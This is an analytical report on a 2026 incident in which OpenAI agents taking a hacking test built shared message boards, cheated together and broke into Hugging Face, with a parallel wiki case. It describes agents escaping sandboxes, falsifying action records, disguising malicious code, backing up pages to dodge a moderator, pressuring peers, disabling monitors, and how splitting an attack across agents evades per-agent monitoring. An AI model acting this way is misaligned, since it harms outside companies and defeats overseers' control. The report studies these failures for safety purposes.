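The agents invented conventions as they needed them. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long to read easily. Other agents with the same task began to use this second mailbox, and then agents elsewhere on the board copied the idea. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. As in the naming game, a convention spread because agents gained by doing what others did, but here nobody had told them to match.

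The agents also needed to avoid undoing each other's work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a job, or post HOLD to ask others to wait. Before doing something risky, it could announce its plan and give others time to post VETO.

These rules worked quite well in one case. A team had stored a replacement for one of the test programs in Artifactory, but the replacement disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It checked how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed this. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

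At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a fairly serious step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and nobody objected in time. Another posted a HOLD and later found that somebody had changed its files anyway.

The agents also had no reliable way to tell who had written a message. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted as somebody else, several began signing messages with cryptographic keys so that readers could check whether they came from the same author. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

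Unlike the agents on Moltbook, these agents did correct each other. Their computing environments sometimes reset without warning, and the agents tried to work out why. An early theory was that the environments were running out of memory, but it lost support after other agents reported resets when they were using very little. False predictions still did some harm, as when one agent wrongly forecast the next wave of resets and others rushed their plans.

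#### The coordinator

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but it could use much more computing before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent thanked it, decided to delegate rather than do everything itself, and became the board's most important coordinator.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

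The coordinator had influence but not much control. Nobody had appointed it, and other agents made about nine in ten assignments. Its share of assignments peaked at about 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when different agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents using the board could therefore keep working when a leading agent stopped taking part or ran out of budget.

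#### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could cause the agent that ran them to fail its own task. For example, to test whether an easier program would replace its target, an agent had to try to shut the target down. If no replacement appeared, the agent could not restore the target and would almost certainly fail.

In other experiments, agents collected information about the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer. The agent had to arrange for this information to reach the board after its run had ended, too late for the agent to use. In one case, half a dozen agents helped a volunteer prepare, and the group learned the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

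The coordinator told some agents to act as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer, sometimes with considerable pressure. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded it of its promise and argued that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned, and that the result would "save hundreds". The agent apparently went ahead. Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently, and it never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

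Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance to pass, so this was less self-sacrificing than it looks. One that still had a very large budget considered giving it up and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In fact, it could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

Not every agent put the group first, either. The agent that first proposed collecting information from the scorer prepared to do so itself, but then decided the risk to its own task was too high and removed its preparations minutes before submitting.

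### The attack on Hugging Face

The interest in Hugging Face began on the morning of 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone on the board had a login. It had noticed a restricted dataset there containing records of another AI model's attempts at a similar security test. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working logins, 14 by OpenAI's count, that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board.

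Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return internal data, including credentials. Another agent reproduced the method and posted its version. Until then, about a fifth of the agents on the board had been involved in activity aimed at Hugging Face. The share rose rapidly from about 06:00 UTC, and around noon hundreds of agents switched over from other projects.

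At about 16:00, an agent got a Hugging Face server to run its commands and became one of the attack's main coordinators. Other agents specialised in particular parts of the attack, which they called lanes. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level control in several of the company's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

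About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it started. They found that over 90% of these agents quickly joined, although some may have contributed only briefly. By that afternoon, the attack accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the board ended their runs. None of the eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators was still running after the early morning. Activity dropped sharply, but the break-in continued, and according to OpenAI's chronology, the remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. The credentials and methods that the stopped agents had posted were still on the board, which must have made it easier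 for the others to continue.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then they had obtained a private file belonging to the similar test, but they had not found a way to fool the ExploitGym scorer. The board's first major coordinator had also sent agents to check whether Hugging Face was hosting the programs they were supposed to break into, but they found no sign of this.

### How OpenAI found out

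On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there, and OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs. The same day, agents that had played no part in the original attack, running on a different unreleased model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator control. Clark had asked about this kind of influence on newcomers in February, though here the earlier agents had left behind working tools as well as text.

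While investigating, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they sent Hugging Face a list to revoke. Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on the list because its attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the attackers, nine days after they had first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July and later set out changes to its security, monitoring and training.

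### Why did the agents join?

The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, so the investigators could look for the reasons agents gave. They took 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and had an AI model label every reason it could find, so an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To reach the scorer or learn how it worked | 97 |
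| To find solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or to divide it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answer to any task and mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer. The labels favour the second explanation. About 60 of the 100 agents were labelled as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. But Wijk and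 colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, and they did not have time to check the labels carefully.

Most of these reasons relate to the task OpenAI had assigned, and only about a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others. The attack therefore looks more like agents cheating together on a task than a conspiracy.

Wanting to pass the test doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely asked for anything in return. The investigators saw no agents trying to benefit from the board while leaving the work to others. In their chains of thought, agents wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective". Some may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings.

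Few agents seem to have known clearly how Hugging Face would help. The first agent to get a server to run its commands had only hoped to find hidden records that might contain something new, for its own task or for others. Agents with large budgets and an impossible task could explore for such vague reasons.

### Did they know it was wrong?

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An isolated agent could also have cited the impossible task, but it could not have seen what its peers were doing.

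Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that came across another agent's work, recognised it as malicious and decided to stay away. Because of the ethical risk, a second agent chose not to use a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it kept investigating with other stolen credentials.

In another case, an objection on the board stopped an agent from sending an email. The agent had gained access to somebody else's email account and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked for consent on the board. Another agent, 38148c, which had found both the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. A shared board can evidently spread restraint as well as bad ideas,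 though here the restraint applied to one email during a large break-in.

These were exceptions. More than 90% of established board members quickly joined the attack, and some of the rest may have been busy with their own tasks rather than objecting.

No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the message board.

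Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, and mostly tried to get past automated checks. There were exceptions, such as an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as a temporary diagnostic.

### How reliable are the accounts?

The outside investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They collected about 1,300 transcripts and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in that collection or to a script an agent had written. So they probably had transcripts for nearly all the agents that mattered on the main board, though some transcripts had gaps.

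But the investigation was limited in scope. OpenAI set the period it formally covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation left out how the first board developed in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The main source for these events is OpenAI, which has an interest in how they look. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

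OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' account, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Neither report gives the full prompt that the agents received. Forlini asked OpenAI about the prompt and got no comment.

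Most awkwardly, the investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the disguised malicious code case didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they say they could not rule it out.

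The number of messages and the dates of the main events don't depend much on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement, and Hugging Face's own investigation supports parts of the chronology. But the labels for the agents' motives and the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depend on it heavily. If its labels were too charitable, there may have been more deception than the report describes. It may also have made the agents seem better organised than they were, as the investigators suspected.

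## Did the message board make the difference?

The agents would probably have cheated without a message board, but far fewer of them would have attacked the same company. The best check would be to repeat the July tests with the same agents and no way for them to read each other's output, as the isolation test requires. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. That leaves indirect evidence from OpenAI's analysis of other causes, from similar incidents, and from records of what the agents learned from each other.

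### What else drove the agents?

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages that led agents away from their assigned goal. The message board is therefore one of the causes in OpenAI's account, but OpenAI's report has more evidence about the other two.

Whether an agent used the board depended largely on whether its task was impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents discussed at most 15 of the other 700 tasks. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, though. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved as intended. That is more than 22%, so either the estimate is too high or models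 sometimes got the right answer in an unintended way.

OpenAI also gave some agents the budget to reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board, perhaps partly because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across other agents' messages.

Training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into where the library was stored, copied it, and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a site that had no setting for this. It took administrator control of its own environment and changed the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed old records from one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that this kind of probing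 had become more common as training went on.

OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate. Its agents normally collaborate through an official messaging tool, and OpenAI thinks some of them learned from this to look for other agents even when they didn't have the tool. In the training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. Serious cases, such as sharing data that another agent wasn't supposed to have, rose sharply but were still much rarer than milder ones.

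The prompt may have been just as important. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models broke into surrounding systems while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use, a change unrelated to how agents communicate.

Several of these causes would make an agent more likely both to find the board and to break into things, so a simple comparison of agents that did and didn't use the board would exaggerate its effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents have impossible tasks and large budgets. Of these, 60% find the board, and half attack an outside system whether or not they have found it. Of the other 9,000, 1% find the board and 1% attack, again with no connection between the two. Agents on the board would then attack 44% of the time and the rest would attack 3%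 of the time, even though the board has no effect in this example.

Training in collaboration can have little effect on an agent that has nobody to talk to, so if it contributed to the attack, it probably did so through the message board.

### A board without a comparable attack

In September 2026, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that agents had built another board on an old German programming wiki, which people had edited only about 20 times in ten years. They published their findings on Collusion Wiki, which includes about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. That is about five posts per name, compared with almost 60 messages and files per agent on the main board in July.

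These agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits, usually in five rounds. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of 43 and a half minutes, when it could search the web but didn't know the next question. Once it received that question, it had 65 seconds to answer. Many agents received questions that other agents had already answered. If an agent could find its next question on the wiki, it could work on it for the whole break, about 40 times the official limit.

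OpenAI intended the agents to have read-only access to the internet. They got around this and made their first successful edit to the German wiki on 24 May. At first they mostly posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they started writing to each other in large numbers, and made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They asked for answers, pooled their results, and stored parts of a large education dataset across several pages. One agent posted a way around its sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that the method had worked. Agents also tried to attack the wiki and to pose as its administrator.

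The agents also tried to protect the board. According to Willison, a human moderator first cleaned up their posts on 2 June. On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

The wiki almost certainly made it easier to cheat. An isolated agent could search the web freely during the break, but it couldn't find out its next question, because that information came from agents that had already seen it. We can't tell from the posts how much the agents' scores improved or how many of the shared answers were right.

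Even so, nobody has reported an attack from the wiki on the scale of the one on Hugging Face, most likely because the wiki agents could get what they needed from each other. On ExploitGym, agents had a way to calculate the answers within hours, but wrongly believed they couldn't use it, so they kept looking for something else. The wiki agents also had much less time, and their task had nothing to do with hacking. A board therefore isn't enough to cause a large attack, and what agents do with one seems to depend on what they still need to finish their task.

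### What is confirmed about the wiki?

The researchers inferred that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Many used names like "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 agent edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Soon after an edit, a ChatGPT web-reading tool usually fetched the same page. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.

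Other conclusions are less certain. The researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or taking a test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) said the activity was probably a test of hacking ability, but that doesn't fit the questions in the posts. The researchers also think OpenAI's staff discovered the wiki and stopped the agents. From 21 June, 55 internet addresses that they attribute to OpenAI employees visited the wiki, and the agents' activity stopped the next day. This evidence is suggestive, but OpenAI could have ended the run for another reason.

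When Reuters reported the story in September, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that company officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also said it and others needed to be more open about such incidents.

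The researchers believe that the wiki agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and an agent left the first note for others in Artifactory the next day. If the two groups were separate, a habit learned in training would explain the close timing better than coincidence. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been making improvised boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also note that other companies' agents have reportedly done the same.

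After OpenAI erased the first Artifactory board, agents built at least two more there within days, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without a board. Deleting a board is a poor substitute for isolating the agents, because they may build another.

### What did agents do on their own?

Agents sometimes broke into things before they had a message board to learn from, or without any sign that they had used one. The agent that cheated to copy the library and the one that cheated to change the time of the post both seem to have acted alone. The agent that first tried to get online through Artifactory, on 8 May, also seems to have acted alone, although it failed.

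A case from 13 May is closer to what happened in July. An agent in training couldn't find a file it needed and guessed that it might be on Hugging Face. It found a login that a user had accidentally made public, and used it to look for the file. On 26 May other agents found six such logins and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI says that this had no known connection to the July attack. Agents were therefore already using exposed Hugging Face logins about two months before one posted them on the July board. OpenAI does not report that these earlier agents used a board, but that doesn't rule out contact with other agents.

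Isolated agents might also have chosen the same target in July. OpenAI reports that agents in several test runs concluded that Hugging Face might have material relevant to their tasks. They were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, so many could have reached this conclusion separately. A shared target is a correlated failure and isn't good evidence of coordination.

The timing of the attack is much better evidence. Within hours of an agent posting a working way to extract data, the share of the board's agents working on Hugging Face rose from about a fifth to more than 90%. These agents had started at different times and were working on different projects. Each might eventually have had the same idea in isolation, but hundreds probably wouldn't have switched to Hugging Face on the same morning unless they had read about the discovery.

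With tens of thousands of capable agents running at once, some kind of break-in might well have happened without the message board, but an attack by about 700 agents would have been much less likely. Suppose each of 20,000 isolated agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into Hugging Face. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 86%, but on average only two would.

### Why can't these cases settle the question?

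The known cases differ in too many ways to show whether the message board made the difference. The wiki agents had a board and are not known to have carried out a large attack, but they had a different task and far less time. The lone agents in training had no known board, and their break-ins were much smaller, but they may have run on earlier versions of the model and stopped as soon as they had what they needed.

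Nobody knows how complete the list of cases is. Researchers found the wiki because it kept a public record of old edits. A private board might leave no trace outside the company. Within days of the first report, volunteers were finding traces of similar agents on other sites, according to Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). US Representative Greg Casar has asked OpenAI how many times its models gained unauthorised internet access during training and tests, and wrote in a follow-up letter that the question remained unanswered.

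The missing cases could change the conclusion in either direction. If agents had built a hundred boards and only one had led to a serious attack, boards would look less dangerous. If lone agents had broken into many companies unnoticed, the board would look less important as a cause. We would also need to know about runs in which agents had no board and did nothing wrong, which are probably the most common but don't make the news.

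The Hugging Face investigation has a similar problem. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched from 7 July never used the main board, but Wijk and colleagues received only transcripts found by searching for agents that had used it or showed signs of the break-in. They could see what agents did after reading a message, but they had no comparison group of agents that never found the board, so they couldn't tell how often similar agents did the same thing without reading one.

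### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long run. Some of these depended on the board more clearly than others.

The best example is the information about the scorer. An agent's script could collect it only after that agent's own run had ended, so someone else had to read it. Attempts on 9 July confirmed only that something had read the file containing the flag, and attempts on 10 July failed. On 11 July, a volunteer's script sent back part of the scorer's command. An isolated agent couldn't have used this method for its own task, however patient or capable it was.

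The tools for falsifying records are a more mixed example. At least three agents appear to have altered the record of an action before any shared method was in wide use, so a single agent could take the first step without the board. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds later, probably because it had broken something. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent posted a method that others could easily reuse. At least 30 agents had altered their records by the end of the day, and over the next two days agents posted two much better methods. The board let agents copy the first discovery, improve it and learn from each other's crashes.

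The third example is weaker. The agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to break into, and stored them in Artifactory. But each agent needed only one replacement, for its own task, and a capable agent might have built that alone. No agent on the board got the replacements to load during the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and the plan may have been unworkable.

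OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face to "an instance" of the internal model. If one agent did most of the difficult work, the board was less important than one would guess from the number of participants. But in OpenAI's chronology, agents reused each other's methods and credentials, and Wijk and colleagues name one agent as the first to extract data and another as the first to run commands. The successful intruder probably relied on other agents' discoveries.

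Wijk and colleagues caution in a footnote that they didn't run experiments to find out how hard the milestones were, and that they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

This doubt is serious because the board probably stopped some agents from passing. Agents posting there spread the false belief that the scorer would reject a calculated flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Isolated agents that worked out the flag and submitted it would have done better on the test and caused much less damage. So the board may have made the agents worse at their task and more dangerous to everyone else.

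### Was it a warning or an accident?

Ajeya Cotra gave the most alarming interpretation, writing that this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents from six months earlier, Mother Jones reported. Those had typically involved one agent cheating on one task, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped running.

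Cotra worries that a later group of agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. The group could interfere with the systems meant to detect it, recruit newer and more capable models, and gain influence over how the company trained their successors. As the company handed more of its work to agents, the group could end up controlling the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, and fears there may not be another clear warning.

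The July records support part of this scenario. The attack outlasted its main coordinators, and agents running on another model later used tools that earlier agents had left. A shared scratchpad can therefore keep a project going even if none of its original members are still running.

But the agents were mostly still trying to pass a test, and they put little effort into hiding from people. Cotra acknowledges this but argues that they could have hidden more if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. That is possible, but their behavior in July doesn't show that they would adopt such an aim or stick to it for months. Her 50% is also hard to interpret, because there is no agreed scale for how close an incident is to a takeover.

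Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, is mainly concerned about the communication itself. He argues that more capable agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate, and that this could make it easier for them to develop harmful goals of their own. The wiki and the Artifactory boards strongly support the first claim. There is much less evidence for the second, since most of the goals agents discussed came from the tests they were taking.

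The simplest sceptical explanation is reward hacking, which means getting a task scored as done without doing it as intended. Asking other agents for help, altering records and looking for information about the scorer are all useful to an agent trying to get a passing score, so the explanation doesn't require the group to have goals of its own. Reward hacking explains most of the attack well, but not why agents helped others with no benefit to themselves. Training in collaboration could explain that help without any loyalty to the group.

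Another objection is that ExploitGym was too unusual for us to learn much from the incident about agents doing ordinary work. It asked agents to hack, many of its tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. The wiki is good evidence against this, because those agents only had to look up facts, and they still built a board and used it to cheat. The first notes in Artifactory also came from ordinary tasks that depended on missing files. The objection is stronger for the attack on Hugging Face, since no one has found agents with ordinary tasks doing anything similar on that scale.

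A sceptic could also blame the whole incident on poor security. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared login to a system that they could all write to, and staff let the tests continue after an alert. Better security might well have prevented the attack. But the board could still have been an important cause, because the agents had to notice the shared access and decide to communicate before they could use it to help each other.

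The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, which may also have made the group look more organised than it was. One of them half-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones.

### What experiment would decide it?

A good experiment would run the isolation test several times, with some groups of agents sharing a board and others kept apart, each group in its own copy of the test environment. The researchers would replace Hugging Face and other outside services with imitations so nobody could be harmed. They would then compare how many agents left their sandboxes, and how far and how quickly each break-in progressed.

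Researchers would have to count each group as one result, because agents that share a board aren't independent of each other. If 10% of isolated groups and 60% of groups with a board broke into an imitation company, researchers would need about 15 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 36,000 agents at 1,200 per group. That is expensive, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests in July. Tests with smaller groups would cost less but might miss effects that appear only when many agents take part.

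The researchers could also give some groups a fixed file of discoveries from an earlier run, which the agents could read but not reply to. If these groups behaved like the groups with a live board, the information itself would be the main cause, and developers could find much of the danger by showing such files to one agent at a time. If only the live board led to large attacks, the back-and-forth between agents would matter more. Repeating the experiment with solvable tasks would show whether a board is dangerous when agents have no need to cheat.

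The published experiments don't directly test whether the message board made the difference. Park and colleagues compared agents with and without a shared folder, but they measured how many games the agents solved, not whether they broke into anything. OpenAI did measure break-ins in its tests after the incident, but it compared the effects of different instructions. Clark describes a group of agents at Google DeepMind that began cheating while working on maths problems. This shows that such behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI, but it doesn't by itself show what the agents would have done alone.

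OpenAI could learn something with less effort from its existing records. Several agents often had the same ExploitGym task, and some of them presumably never found the board. Researchers could compare agents with the same model, task and budget, checking how often those that never found the board tried to break into outside systems. The comparison would be imperfect, because more inquisitive agents would still have been more likely to find the board. But if agents with impossible tasks and large budgets rarely attacked outside systems unless they had found the board, it would be much harder to blame the attack on the tasks alone.

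## Do safeguards made for single agents work on a network?

In July, OpenAI had switched off many ordinary safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the damage. To measure the models' full hacking ability, it ran ExploitGym without the instructions, filters and reviews that its customers' agents have. The attack on Hugging Face therefore shows little about how well those safeguards work on a group of agents. The safeguard test is stricter, because a risk passes it only if harm still occurs when every agent has the safeguards.

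### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have done

OpenAI's production software and instructions could cut break-ins to less than 1% of the baseline rate, according to the preliminary tests mentioned earlier. The company also says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The first figure is relative, so its meaning depends on the baseline. Suppose that without the safeguards, 200 of 1,000 agents try to break into something. Cutting that to 1% of the baseline leaves two agents. That is a very large improvement if the agents are isolated, but if they share a message board, it also matters how many others join in once one of the two posts a success. In July, more than 90% of established board members joined in. The production instructions might make agents less willing to join as well as less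 willing to start, but OpenAI reports a single rate that doesn't separate the two effects.

OpenAI has since made its claim about monitoring more specific. It replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By OpenAI's chronology, agents had already been exchanging messages on the main board for most of a day or longer by then. The system apparently reacted to the escape, which a single agent can carry out, rather than to the board. This is encouraging because it means a check on individual agents can stop a group even if nobody has noticed the group.

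An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, but in June staff received one and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Both claims come from the company and concern an attack it had already studied, so the replay was an easy test. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Other cases are evidence against relying on monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two October cases in which agents disabled or weakened monitoring, and several others in which agents launched software without it.

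Outside researchers haven't settled whether the safeguards work, because the agreement between OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues excluded that question. To check the claims, researchers could stage incidents OpenAI hadn't seen and count how many the monitors missed. They would also have to run the monitors on ordinary work to count false alarms, and repeat the test of the production instructions with a message board present. METR has asked for most of the access this would take. It wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

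### What a check on one agent can miss

In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says current monitoring is especially likely to miss coordination that is visible only at the group level. The reviews OpenAI described in October mostly follow one agent at a time. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that an AI reviewer reads an agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent then examines anything suspicious.

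A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss an attack that several agents divide among themselves. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm if an agent's record is at least 100 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest agent. Four agents each do part of an attack, and each leaves a record that is only five times as likely to come from an attacker, so none of them sets off the alarm. If the records are otherwise independent, the four together are 5⁴ = 625 times as likely to come from an attack as from honest agents, so a monitor that combined them would catch it.

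But the monitor would have to pick out which four records to combine. If one in ten honest agents leaves a record this suspicious, 1,000 honest agents will leave about 100 such records, which make nearly four million possible groups of four. The monitor needs some sign of contact, such as messages between the agents, to identify which records belong together. That is a good reason to monitor the shared store as well as the agents.

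The problem is much simpler when agents are supposed to be isolated, because then any message between them is a reason to investigate. OpenAI has added checks for attempts by agents to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Its new incident rules will also treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a possible sign of misbehaviour that staff may have to escalate.

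*Instructions from other agents* cause a different difficulty. Many safeguards compare an agent's actions with its instructions, and on a network many of those instructions come from other agents. In July, agents may have taken assignments on the board as instructions. A reviewer that finds an assignment in the context window, followed by an action that carries it out, might judge the agent obedient. OpenAI says it will train and test agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. This should help against unknown agents, but less against a trusted agent that has been misled and passes on a bad instruction through an approved channel.

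Large networks can also produce more records than people can review. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues collected averaged two million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them. AI agents did most of the reading, but they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. A later review of OpenAI's records, to find out which outside systems its agents had entered, was reportedly costing more than $500,000 a day.

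So AI has to do most of the monitoring, and a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it monitors. The records may also be wrong. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This seems inconsistent with the falsified actions in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, unless the monitors read a different copy, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. In September, OpenAI recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). This wouldn't correct a transcript that was already false when it was stored.

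Monitoring more agents also produces more false alarms. OpenAI is moving towards checking agents in its frontier training runs at least every 30 minutes. With 20,000 agents, that would mean 40,000 reviews an hour, and if one in a thousand raised a false alarm, there would be 40 false alarms an hour. If investigating agents dismissed 95% of those, staff would still get two an hour, each of which could pause a run. A company under pressure to finish its training might respond by making the monitors less sensitive. Small signs of coordination would probably be among the first things the monitors stopped catching.

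### Safeguards for the network itself

The most direct measure is to separate the agents properly. Since the summer, OpenAI has cut its frontier training off from the live internet and given the models a stored copy of web pages instead. Only approved agents may communicate. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for gaps. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says these teams try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. This tests the network as well as the individual agent.

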